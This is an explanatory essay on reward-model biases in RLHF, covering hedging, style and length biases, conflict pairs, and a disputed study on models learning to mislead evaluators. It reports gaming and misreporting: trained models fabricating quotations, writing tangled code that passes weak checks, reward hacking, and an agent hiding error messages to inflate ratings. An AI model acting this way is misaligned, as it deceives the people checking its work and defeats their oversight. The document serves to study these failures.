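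The order proposed by Fein and colleagues leaves the same question open, because it doesn't fix the size of the gaps. Suppose a hedge costs L points on a correct answer and gains G points on a wrong one. For a policy that is right with probability q, hedging pays when

(1 − q)G > qL.

At q = 0.6, G has to be more than 1.5 times L. If G and L are equal, a policy that is wrong 40% of the time would get more reward by never hedging.

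Developers could label these pairs by sampling 20 answers to the same question from the model and counting the correct ones. The hedged answer would be preferred if 12 were correct, but not if all 20 were. These labels apply only to the model that produced the samples. If a later model always answers the question correctly, an old label favoring the hedge would wrongly train it to hedge.

### The case against rewarding every hedge

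A policy can easily add a hedge to any answer. If the reward went up whenever an answer contained "I think", the policy could put the phrase in every answer, and the phrase would no longer help readers tell which answers to doubt.

Needless hedges also waste people's time. Zhou and colleagues ran a game in which participants saw a chatbot's answers about capital cities and decided whether to rely on them or look them up. When the chatbot hedged only its wrong answers, participants made the right decision 97% of the time. A second group saw the chatbot hedge five correct answers during the first 20 rounds, and made the right decision in 66% of the miscalibrated rounds. A third group saw five emphatic wrong answers instead, and made the right decision in 76% of those rounds.

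The effects of the confident errors lasted longer. Once the chatbot's stated certainty became accurate, the group that had seen needless hedges recovered to 98%, while the group that had seen confident errors reached 86%. Each group had only 25 participants, but the result gives some reason to treat a confident error as worse than a needless hedge, even if the hedge causes more mistakes at first.

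Verbal hedges are also vague. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and interpret "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. People also hedge to be polite or to avoid blame, so a reward model trained on human judgements could learn to reward politeness instead of accuracy.

Language models show something similar. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different imagined roles. Models playing a citizen addressing a monarch almost always expressed uncertainty, but most did so much less consistently in a neutral setting. Since the questions were no harder in the citizen role, the extra hedges were little use for judging the chance of error.

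### Tests that make guessing pay

Questions with known answers could provide an independent check on people and reward models, which both tend to undervalue hedges, but the scoring rule can also undervalue them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still score an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer that contains false claims.

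Under right-or-wrong marking, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. If a model is 60% confident in its best answer, giving that answer has an expected score of 0.6. Even at 5% confidence, guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

Now subtract 3 points for each wrong answer. The expected score of guessing becomes

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6,

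so abstaining, which still scores 0, is better. At 80% confidence the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the model should answer.

More generally, if the penalty for an error is t/(1 − t), answering pays only when the model's confidence is above t. A penalty of 3 sets the threshold at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

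Right-or-wrong marking affects training too. If a program gives the policy 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, reinforcement learning will favour a guess over an admission of ignorance, even without an annotator. Kalai and colleagues also argue that developers optimise their models for the tests that dominate public rankings, so adding one test for hallucinations won't help much while the others still reward guessing. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure how much of today's overconfidence comes from marking rules.

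Some false statements arise before preference labels or marking rules can affect the model. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to imitate text will make errors even if the text contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Post-training could teach the model to abstain in those cases, but only if abstaining is rewarded more than guessing.

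One proposal is to add penalties for wrong answers to the established tests and state the confidence threshold in each question's instructions. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers. The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film date. Stating it at least gives every model the same rules. The proposal covers only answering and abstaining, so it wouldn't show whether the hedge in "91 probably isn't prime" was needless.

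Stating the threshold also lets a tester ask the same question under several thresholds and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A model that is right 60% of the time on such questions should answer when the threshold is 50% and say "I don't know" when it is 75%.

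## What open preference datasets leave out

A reward model can learn to reward polish from labels that are mostly right. Suppose it gives an answer a points for being correct and b points for being polished. Every training pair sets a correct, polished answer against a wrong, plain one, and annotators choose the correct one 88% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of 88% means a gap of 2 points, so the labels establish only that

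a + b = 2.

The labels fit equally well whether the reward model scores answers only on correctness (a = 2, b = 0) or only on polish (a = 0, b = 2). In a conflict pair, where the gap is a − b, the correct answer would win 88% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. Ten times as many pairs like those already labeled would give a more precise estimate of a + b but leave the split between a and b just as uncertain.

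If we add some conflict pairs and annotators choose the correct answer in 70% of them, a − b is 0.85, so a = 1.42 and b = 0.58. If they choose the correct answer in only 40%, a − b is −0.41, so a = 0.80 and b = 1.20.

If annotators choose the correct answer in 70% of conflict pairs, the dataset's main fault was that it lacked such pairs, and collecting them largely corrects it. If they choose it in only 40%, they favour polished wrong answers, and the dataset needs better labels, because more conflict pairs from the same people would only measure their mistake more accurately.

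In this two-number model, a hundred conflict pairs would give a fairly good estimate of how often annotators choose the correct answer. If they chose it in 70 of the pairs, the true rate would probably lie between 61% and 79%, and *a* between 1.2 and 1.7. A real reward model has billions of parameters and must handle many kinds of polish, so it needs far more pairs.

When preference labels don't settle how much to reward style and how much to reward quality, the balance depends partly on the reward model. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, an account of how Nvidia trained a family of open models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared reward models with between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on the same preference data. The smaller ones tended to respond more to an answer's style than to its overall quality. Policies trained against the smaller models also lost more of their score when the test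 controlled for style.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested what reward models have learned about polish by separately varying five features of answers: length, structure (such as lists in place of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They counted an answer as vague if it made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

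For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original answer because rewriting can change an answer in unintended ways, and these changes are more likely to cancel out when both answers have been rewritten.

Three people then judged each pair. Crowdworkers did this for four of the features, but the researchers judged the answers for vagueness themselves because those questions were about research on language processing. They also scored the pairs with four public reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of about 80,000 preference pairs.

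The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. The models chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs, also far more often than people did. But they chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did.

The reward models scored the answer with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. The models didn't favour jargon overall, but they penalised it much less than people did. They also disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. Independent choices at these rates would have led to disagreement on about 48%, so the models' scores gave essentially no information about which of these answers people would prefer.

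The reward models chose the more sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time, versus about 50% for people. A developer who replaced a reward model with a language-model judge to avoid the other biases could therefore make sycophancy worse.

People's choices were a rather unstable standard for individual pairs. The researchers counted a unanimous vote as full agreement and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. Actual agreement averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. People clearly preferred shorter answers on average, but they hardly agreed on which pairs were exceptions. The difference between 60.1% and 33.7% is therefore better evidence than any count of how often models and people disagreed about length.

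The study also measures taste rather than accuracy. In most pairs, the two answers were supposed to have the same content, so people's choices can be used to estimate b separately from a. A reward model that matched people's choices perfectly on these pairs could still fail to recognise a false claim.

### Imbalances in the training labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork pairs. When only one answer was formatted as a list, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. The researchers suggest that reward models learn such imbalances as shortcuts and exaggerate them.

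This explanation fits the results only partly. The imbalance was larger for structure than for jargon, yet the reward models' preference for structure matched people's. The reward models also chose jargon less often in the experiment than it was preferred in the training labels. People chose jargon in only about a fifth of pairs, so they differed from those labels more than the reward models did.

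The most likely reason is that the answers in the experiment were meant to differ only in jargon. In ordinary training pairs, an answer with technical terms may also be more precise or more complete, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities led the annotator to choose it. People could see that the added jargon contributed nothing, but the reward models had presumably been trained on few pairs that would teach them this. The same kind of pair was missing in the example with a and b.

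The reward models' preference for length and vagueness is harder to explain. Both features had much the same correlation with the labels in the training data as in the new human judgements, but the reward models favoured them more. An overall imbalance in the labels can't alone account for that. The cause could lie in the language models underlying the reward models, or in combinations of features that a simple correlation misses.

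The paper describes the Skywork labels as human, but the collection merges several datasets, and language models may have supplied some of the labels. If so, a reward model trained on them may have learned a bias that human annotators never had.

### Adding the missing pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models by training them further on new pairs, between 500 and 1,000 for each feature. To make each pair, they took an existing one in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the label. In a jargon pair, for instance, the chosen answer was plain and the rejected one was full of jargon. If the original label correctly identified the better answer, the new pair resembles a conflict pair.

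The table shows the changes in percentage points. A negative number in the last column means the reward models came closer to people's choices.

| Added feature | Change in how often reward models chose it | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
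| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

After training, the reward models' agreement with people clearly improved only on jargon and vagueness. The models chose longer answers less often, which brought their overall rate closer to people's, but they became little better at predicting which longer answers people would like. Their average RewardBench scores hardly changed.

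Estimated disagreement was slightly higher for structure and sycophancy, though chance could explain both differences. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had not over-rewarded either feature to begin with.

The example with a and b shows how overcorrection happens. A developer who constructs conflict pairs usually labels them all in favour of the better answer. If the reward model learns to predict a 98% win rate on these pairs, a − b becomes 3.89. Together with a + b = 2, this gives a = 2.95 and b = −0.95, so the reward model penalises polish and would score the harder-to-read of two correct answers higher.

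To prevent this, developers could add human-labeled pairs of answers that differ only in polish, which would determine b directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues had people judge such pairs to test the reward models, and they could also be useful in training.

### Ties, specialist questions and unfamiliar answers

Ties are the easiest omission to document. HelpSteer3 has about 40,000 pairs with scores from −3 to 3, where 0 means the two answers are about equally good. Wang and colleagues removed the pairs that scored 0, which left 36,000. They could then use the usual loss function, which requires a preferred answer in each pair, but removing ties can make polish look more valuable than annotators thought it was.

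Suppose 100 pairs contain equally correct answers, one more polished than the other. Annotators call 60 of the pairs ties, choose the polished answer in 30 and choose the plain one in 10. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, the polished answers win 60% of the time and b is 0.41. If developers discard the ties, they lose the 60 judgements that polish didn't matter. The polished answers then win 75% of the remaining pairs, and b rises to 1.10.

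A score of 0 can also mean that both answers are equally wrong. Preference labels alone can't show how many pairs have two wrong answers, so someone would have to check the answers to find out. The datasets also leave out admissions of ignorance, as the missing comparisons for hedged answers showed.

There is less evidence on specialist questions. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) audited five open DPO datasets. A language model sorted the prompts by task, and requests for information made up 37% to 51% of the four general datasets. Editing, role-play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2% to 6%. But these categories don't distinguish a question about a capital city from one about drug interactions.

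The same language model rated most prompts as medium or hard, which is some evidence that open datasets don't contain only easy questions. But judging the answer to a hard prompt, such as a long mathematics exercise, doesn't necessarily require a doctor or a lawyer. It would be more useful to record what someone needs to know to check each answer and whether the annotator knew it.

Another gap appears only after training begins, when the reward model scores answers from a policy that keeps changing. Wang and colleagues found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made reinforcement learning unstable or caused it to collapse, so they reused prompts from the preference data.

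They also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, where they expected the reward model to be less reliable than an automatic check. In an early experiment, including mathematics prompts had reduced performance on a mathematics competition test by 2%. Using familiar prompts only reduces the problem, because the policy can still learn to give unfamiliar answers to them. The larger reward models handled such answers better.

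### Filtering can remove the useful pairs

Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with FsfairX, a separate reward model. In the four general datasets, the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. They call the remaining pairs potentially misaligned and conclude that the chosen answer is often not the better one.

Many of those labels may well be wrong. HelpSteer also contains many pairs whose answers get similar scores, so the labels for those pairs may be nearly arbitrary. But disagreement between a label and a reward model doesn't show which is wrong. If FsfairX has the usual bias toward polish, its scores will conflict most often with labels that correctly favour a plain answer.

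The researchers used the scores as a filter when they built a new dataset, UltraMix. They selected pairs for prompt quality, task type and agreement with FsfairX.

Suppose a dataset has 500 conflict pairs and annotators chose the correct answer in 350 of them. A filter then keeps only the pairs in which a reward model scores the annotators' choice higher. If the model scores the correct answer higher in only 40% of conflict pairs, independently of the annotators' choices, the filter keeps 140 of the 350 correct labels and 90 of the 150 incorrect ones. Fewer than half of the conflict pairs remain, and the share with correct labels falls from 70% to 61%.

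UltraMix nevertheless did well on tests with known answers. It has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. A Llama model trained on UltraMix averaged 56.0% across 14 tests, compared with 54.0% with TuluDPO, and its TruthfulQA score rose from 56.8% to 63.3%. The selection as a whole seems to have helped.

These gains don't show that the filter kept the right conflict pairs. Many of the tests use multiple-choice questions or short numerical answers, so a policy can't raise its score much through presentation. A more direct check would be to verify which answers were correct in a sample of the pairs that FsfairX rejected.

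### Building conflict pairs on purpose

Wang and colleagues made difficult pairs by taking the good answer from a weaker language model and the bad answer from a stronger one, so the reward model couldn't succeed by picking the stronger model's answer. They adapted the idea from earlier work on OffsetBias, a dataset meant to reduce such biases.

To get a bad answer from the stronger model, the researchers had a language model rewrite each prompt to be slightly off-topic and gave the stronger model the rewritten version. Its reply could be fluent and accurate but didn't answer the original question. For the prompt "Is 91 a prime number?", the rewritten version might ask about 97. The stronger model would carefully explain why 97 is prime, and the weaker model would say that 91 is 7 times 13.

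This pair teaches the reward model to reject a polished but irrelevant answer, but not a polished claim that 91 is prime, because the model can choose correctly by noticing that one answer discusses the wrong number. Wang and colleagues also told strong models to write subtly wrong answers to the original prompts, but they report that this was unsuccessful and don't explain why. A model may make its mistakes too obvious, or it may fail to make any, which would leave the pair mislabeled.

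It is also unclear how much the off-topic pairs contributed, because the researchers varied the underlying language model rather than the data in the reward model comparisons they report. Roughly 36,000 of the final dataset's 82,000 pairs must have been generated, since the rest came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

Code is better suited to constructing subtle errors because a developer can insert a bug into a working program and run both versions to confirm that only the original works. The label then doesn't depend on anyone's taste. The developer also has to remove clues such as a comment that points out the bug or an explanation that appears only beside the working version. Otherwise the reward model can learn to detect the clue instead of whether the code works.

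Djuhera and colleagues found pairs in the Code-Preference-Pairs dataset whose two programs did the same thing, but the chosen answer had additional commentary. Such pairs reward explanation and give no information about which program works. Other pairs may be easy to judge because the rejected program has an obvious fault, such as a syntax error.

Even so, training on this dataset improved a Llama model's score on HumanEval, a test that runs the model's programs, from 57.9% to 70.7%. None of the other four datasets raised it as much. The same training reduced its score on school science questions from 55.0% to 45.1%, so developers can't rely on pairs from one field to teach correctness in general.

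Another approach keeps the existing pairs and adds information about why one answer is better. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model that writes out its reasoning. The model lists the differences between two answers, classifies each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, and chooses a winner. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward only if it chooses the labelled winner, and the reward is larger if its differences and criteria also match a list of reference reasons.

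When Chen and colleagues used ordinary training, which rewarded only the correct choice, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.2% to 85.4%, but accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that varies style separately from content, fell from 73.5% to 71.8%. The share of correct choices without matching reasons nearly doubled, from 11.5% to 21.6%. More training on the same labels had apparently strengthened the shortcuts those labels allowed. When they also rewarded matching reasons, accuracy rose to 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench, and the share without matching reasons fell to 5.1%.

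The reference reasons came from a language model, so a reason that matches them may still be wrong. Chen and colleagues also discarded examples in which that model disagreed with the original label. As with FsfairX, this filtering could remove the conflict pairs that would be most useful to both the reward model and its teacher.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

All these methods are meant to give a reward model better preferences, but the developers' goal is a better policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how a correction that reduces one bias can push the policy towards another.

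They trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

new reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100.

The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran the training four times at each setting. At λ = 8, shortening an answer by 34 tokens (words or parts of words) adds about 2.7 points to its score, as much as the gap between two answers when the better one wins 94% of the time.

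| λ | Average length (tokens) | Average stated confidence | Accuracy: TriviaQA | Accuracy: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. Accuracy stayed the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. On TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer itself, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points at the strongest setting, yet the model stated slightly more confidence in its answers. The score for how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance.

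Lamparth and colleagues argue that the length penalty led the policy to seek reward by sounding confident instead of by writing longer answers. Cutting a hedge shortens an answer, and reward models often prefer answers without hedges. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy near their starting levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the changes.

For example, suppose a reward model gives one point each for correctness, length and a confident tone. A long, hedged, correct answer gets 2 points, and a short, confident, wrong one gets 1. The point for length is a bias, but here it offsets the point for confidence. If the developers remove the length point, both answers score 1. If a policy initially gave the two answers equally often, then after optimization with β = 1 the wrong answer's share would be 27% with the length point and 50% without it.

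The experiment gives stronger evidence that accuracy fell than it gives for this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points, so most of the increase in overconfidence came from the model being wrong more often. The researchers didn't directly test whether the trained policy's rewards had come to depend more on confidence, or whether the policy refused more questions. The strong penalty may simply have damaged how the policy answered open questions. The experiment also used only one reward model, one policy and one set of training prompts, and the 95% interval for the lowest accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

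Their mathematical argument doesn't depend on this experiment. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or lowers the true reward. This holds even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. The same corrected reward model can have different effects on different starting policies, because those policies produce different answers.

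They also retested a published correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the effect. It reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across answers to many prompts. But best-of-N sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the correction left three of the four newer reward models with a stronger correlation than before, now favouring shorter answers. A different length correction, based on the method Fein and colleagues used for hedges, improved the chosen answers for four of five reward models.

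The recommended alternative is to optimise a policy against the reward model before and after the correction, then compare the answers for correctness and for changes in other features. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported all of this. Twelve of the works showed that the optimised answers improved, but these works didn't adequately track other biases.

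Tracking length, confidence and sycophancy can reveal a shift among those three but not a shift towards a feature that nobody measured, so developers also need a measure of correctness that doesn't come from the reward model. In the length experiment, the shorter answers and steady MMLU score would have suggested that the correction had worked. Only the trivia questions with known answers showed that the policy had become less accurate.

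## A disputed experiment: does RLHF teach models to convince rather than to be right?

When a policy exploits a reward model with absurdly long or evasive answers, people notice and developers can retrain it. The failure is much harder to catch if the answers also convince the people who check them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happened in an ordinary training setup. After RLHF, people approved more of a model's answers, although hardly any more of them were correct.

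*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in the conference's blog track that faults in the code may have produced much of the result (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

### Correctness, approval and reward

Wen and colleagues distinguished three measures of an answer. True correctness is what developers want, but establishing it usually takes experts and plenty of time. Human approval is whether one person, given a few minutes, judges the answer correct. The training reward is the automatic score that stands in for human approval during training.

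RLHF directly raises the training reward. If human approval also rises but correctness doesn't, the policy has learned to persuade people whose verdicts weren't used in its training. The researchers call this "U-sophistry" (U for "unintended") to distinguish it from experiments in which researchers instruct a model to deceive, as Sharma and colleagues did in their test of misconceptions.

The researchers chose two tasks with known answers. The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, they kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, a small Llama 2 model, had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used problems from APPS, which had an average of 34 tests each. The policy for this task was a small DeepSeek model, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

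The researchers trained the reading policy in two experiments. One used a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The other used a general reward model trained on about 39,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they watched how their evaluators worked. Because the evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, the researchers gave the policy a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness correlated at only 0.49 with the verdicts.

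### What the evaluators approved

For the reading task, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per question. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could do little more than search for the relevant part. For the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

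The researchers tested both versions of each model on 250 questions. Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, while the evaluators' verdicts changed a great deal:

| Measure | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
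| Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions the model failed.

With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. If correctness stayed the same, approving more wrong answers would have raised the approval and error rates by the same amount. Approval rose by 6.0 points but errors rose by 15.6, which implies that the evaluators also rejected more right answers. Training seems to have weakened the connection between how good an argument looked and whether it was right, rather than making every answer more convincing.

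Laziness doesn't explain the errors either. On the reading task, evaluators used their full three minutes for both versions' answers. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In all three experiments, most evaluators made more errors when judging the model trained with RLHF, although with only ten programmers, the increase on the programming task was barely significant (p = 0.049).

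As a control, the researchers repeated the training but rewarded the models for actual correctness. The models then gave more correct answers, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less. On the reading task, people often chose "unsure" because this reward did not improve the models' arguments.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The trained reading model supported its wrong answers with better-looking evidence. On a question about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the starting model chose the wrong option and defended it with vague remarks about publishers investing in their operations. The trained model chose the same option but produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and gains of billions of dollars a year. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited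 the statistics as a reason.

In other cases, the trained model quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option. An evaluator who searches for the quotation will find it, so these fragments pass a quick check. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The starting model sometimes began by arguing for option A and ended by arguing for B, which made the mistake obvious. The trained model argued for the same option throughout and made subtler errors of cause and effect.

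On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the evaluator wrote. One passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clear layout let the evaluator find the mistake easily. The trained model generally used fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their tests instead of reading the code. It also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

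The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method had scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. On the RLHF-trained programming model, it did little better than guessing.

### What the reading model never saw

Chandna and colleagues first ran the original code and reproduced the basic pattern for the general reward, which rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that each of their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released also strongly favored one letter, answering B in 88.5% of cases.

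The cause seemed to be that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o was a fairly reliable judge of this, since it picked the right answer from the full passage more than 90% of the time. A policy that correctly answered every question that was still answerable and guessed the rest would score about 57%.

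The original accuracy figures are consistent with guessing. As Chandna and colleagues read them, the policy's accuracy on two-option questions went from about 52% before RLHF to about 50% afterwards.

The reward models received even less information than the policy. They were given the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the passage. The task-specific model was also trained without the passage. The verdicts it was trained on came from earlier work in which people had other help, including a tool that marked whether a quotation appeared in the text. Careful human labels are of limited use if the reward model doesn't have the information they were based on.

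A reward model in this position can still prefer options that are plausible on general grounds, but it can't reward an answer for agreeing with the passage. As an invented example, suppose a policy guesses between two options and argues persuasively for 20% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. The reward model scores persuasive arguments 2 points higher than plain ones and gives nothing extra for a right answer. With β at 1, optimisation raises the share of persuasive arguments to 65% and leaves accuracy at 50%. If evaluators approve 80% of persuasive wrong answers and 40% of plain wrong answers, their approval of wrong answers rises from 48% to 66%. The published pattern is much the same.

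If the reward model can read the passage and adds 1 point for a right answer, accuracy rises to 73%. The share of wrong answers that are approved still rises to 66%, because the reward for persuasive arguments hasn't changed. But since fewer answers are wrong, those that are both wrong and approved fall from 24% of all answers to 18%. Without the passage, they would have risen to 33%.

### Training with the full story

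Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the general reward model the whole passage. Llama 2 can handle only 4,096 tokens, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1 8B, which can handle about 128,000. They also rewrote the instructions for both models and had the policy reason before answering. The original policy had answered first and then justified its answer.

This time the reward and accuracy rose together. Accuracy went from 49% to 72%, although the training curve in the appendix starts at 36% and ends at 70%. A model guessing between two options would score 50%, so the curve's low starting point probably includes answers that the model failed to finish. Incomplete answers also increased temporarily early in training.

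This is good evidence that the original setup prevented the policy from learning the reading task. It is weaker evidence about what caused the reward hacking, because the model, the prompts and the information all changed at once. To separate these effects, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed the information again.

| Information available | Original model and prompts | Newer model and prompts |
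|---|---|---|
| Passage cut short for the policy, missing for the reward model | Reward rose; accuracy went from about 52% to about 50% | Accuracy stayed close to chance; no reward hacking |
| Full passage for both | Not tested | Reward rose; accuracy went from 49% to 72% |

The two rows for the newer model differ only in whether the passage was included, so the passage accounts for the large gain in accuracy. But the reward hacking had disappeared before the researchers put the passage back, which contradicts the claim in their summary that the reward hacking was due entirely to the missing information. The newer model or the prompts must have mattered too, and the researchers didn't test those separately. They had a small academic budget, and each run took eight Nvidia A100 processors about three days.

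The disappearance of reward hacking also depends on a small difference in accuracy. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy. The original policy met this definition because its accuracy fell by about two points, from just above chance to chance. A policy that stays at chance doesn't meet it, even if its arguments become more persuasive. The re-examination couldn't show whether that happened because it had no human evaluators, who are necessary to measure persuasiveness.

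The same omission limits the conclusion from the successful run. As in the invented example, a policy can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become more convincing. To find out whether that happened here, evaluators would need to judge the new policy's wrong answers, given the passage and the same three minutes.

Researchers could also test the empty cell in the table. An average passage doesn't fit into Llama 2's context window, but they could select the pages that contain the answer and give those to both the old policy and its reward model. If accuracy then rose and the reward hacking stopped, the missing information would be the likely cause of the hacking. Chandna and colleagues think Llama 2 would probably have learned to answer truthfully under those conditions, because doing so would have increased its reward so much.

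They didn't retrain with the task-specific reward either. Their criticism applies at least as strongly to that reward, because the reward model was trained without any passages, but nobody has measured how much difference this made.

### The original researchers' reply

In a reply printed with another version of the critique, the original researchers defended the missing information as part of the design. They said people with limited time can't check every argument against a long article, so a reward model that doesn't see the article imitates flawed human supervision. They added that popular training software often truncates text. The largest AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid this, but many others don't.

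They also denied that a flawed reward makes the deception intentional. They hadn't instructed the model to mislead anyone, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree and that people could disagree about the threshold.

The point about limited time has some force, since annotators do approve claims they haven't checked. But an evaluator with three minutes can still search the passage for a suspicious quotation and reject the answer if the quotation isn't there. The original reward models didn't have the passage, so they couldn't penalise even a crudely invented quotation in this way.

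The defence also doesn't justify truncating the policy's copy of the text. Weak supervision is a reason to limit what the judge knows, but a policy can't learn to answer from pages it never receives, whatever the judge. Truncation may have been common in research code, but a developer who found that it made most training questions unanswerable would surely fix it. The paper described its methods as standard practice and mentioned neither limitation, so readers had no reason to suspect that the reading result depended on them.

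The control with true correctness as the reward partly supports both sides. The model gave more right answers with this reward, so it could learn something about the questions, and flaws in the original reward must have contributed to the original result. But the control removed every flaw at once, including the missing passage, so it can't show what would happen with an ordinary reward model that can read the passage but has human biases.

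### The programming result

The criticism of the programming experiment is milder. The experiment's code cut the problem descriptions to 384 tokens, which shortened roughly 30% of them (about 35% in Chandna and colleagues' summary). It also limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. A program that runs past the limit will usually fail, so training could favor compact code whether or not it misled people. This is a plausible alternative explanation for the missing helper functions.

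The length limits explain less of the main result. The trained model wrote programs that passed easy tests and failed harder ones, as one would expect from the reward alone, since it required a program to pass only the two easiest tests. A shortened description could also cause this pattern by hiding a special case, but only in problems that were too long.

The critics doubted that truncation explains most of the effect here. They checked that the starting model solved about 35% of the problems, much as in the original paper, but they didn't retrain it with longer limits. The result still counts as evidence, but it isn't strong, because the training had an uncorrected fault, there were only ten evaluators and the p-value was borderline. It is also specific to a reward that the researchers had modelled on the habits of these evaluators, who then judged programs trained on that reward.

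### When the judge can't check

Neither side disputes that optimising for human feedback can teach a policy to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues say it has already happened in products trained on user ratings. They question how often it happens in standard training on annotators' labels, which the reading experiment can't show. The experiment does illustrate that if a judge lacks the information needed to check an answer, training will reward whatever makes the answer look right to that judge. This narrower claim doesn't depend on which side is right about intentions.

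*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) develops this claim mathematically, for evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. In one set of examples, an agent carries out tasks in a computer terminal and the evaluator sees only a log of the output. If the agent hides its error messages, the log shows no errors and the evaluator may rate a failed task too highly. The paper calls this deceptive inflation.

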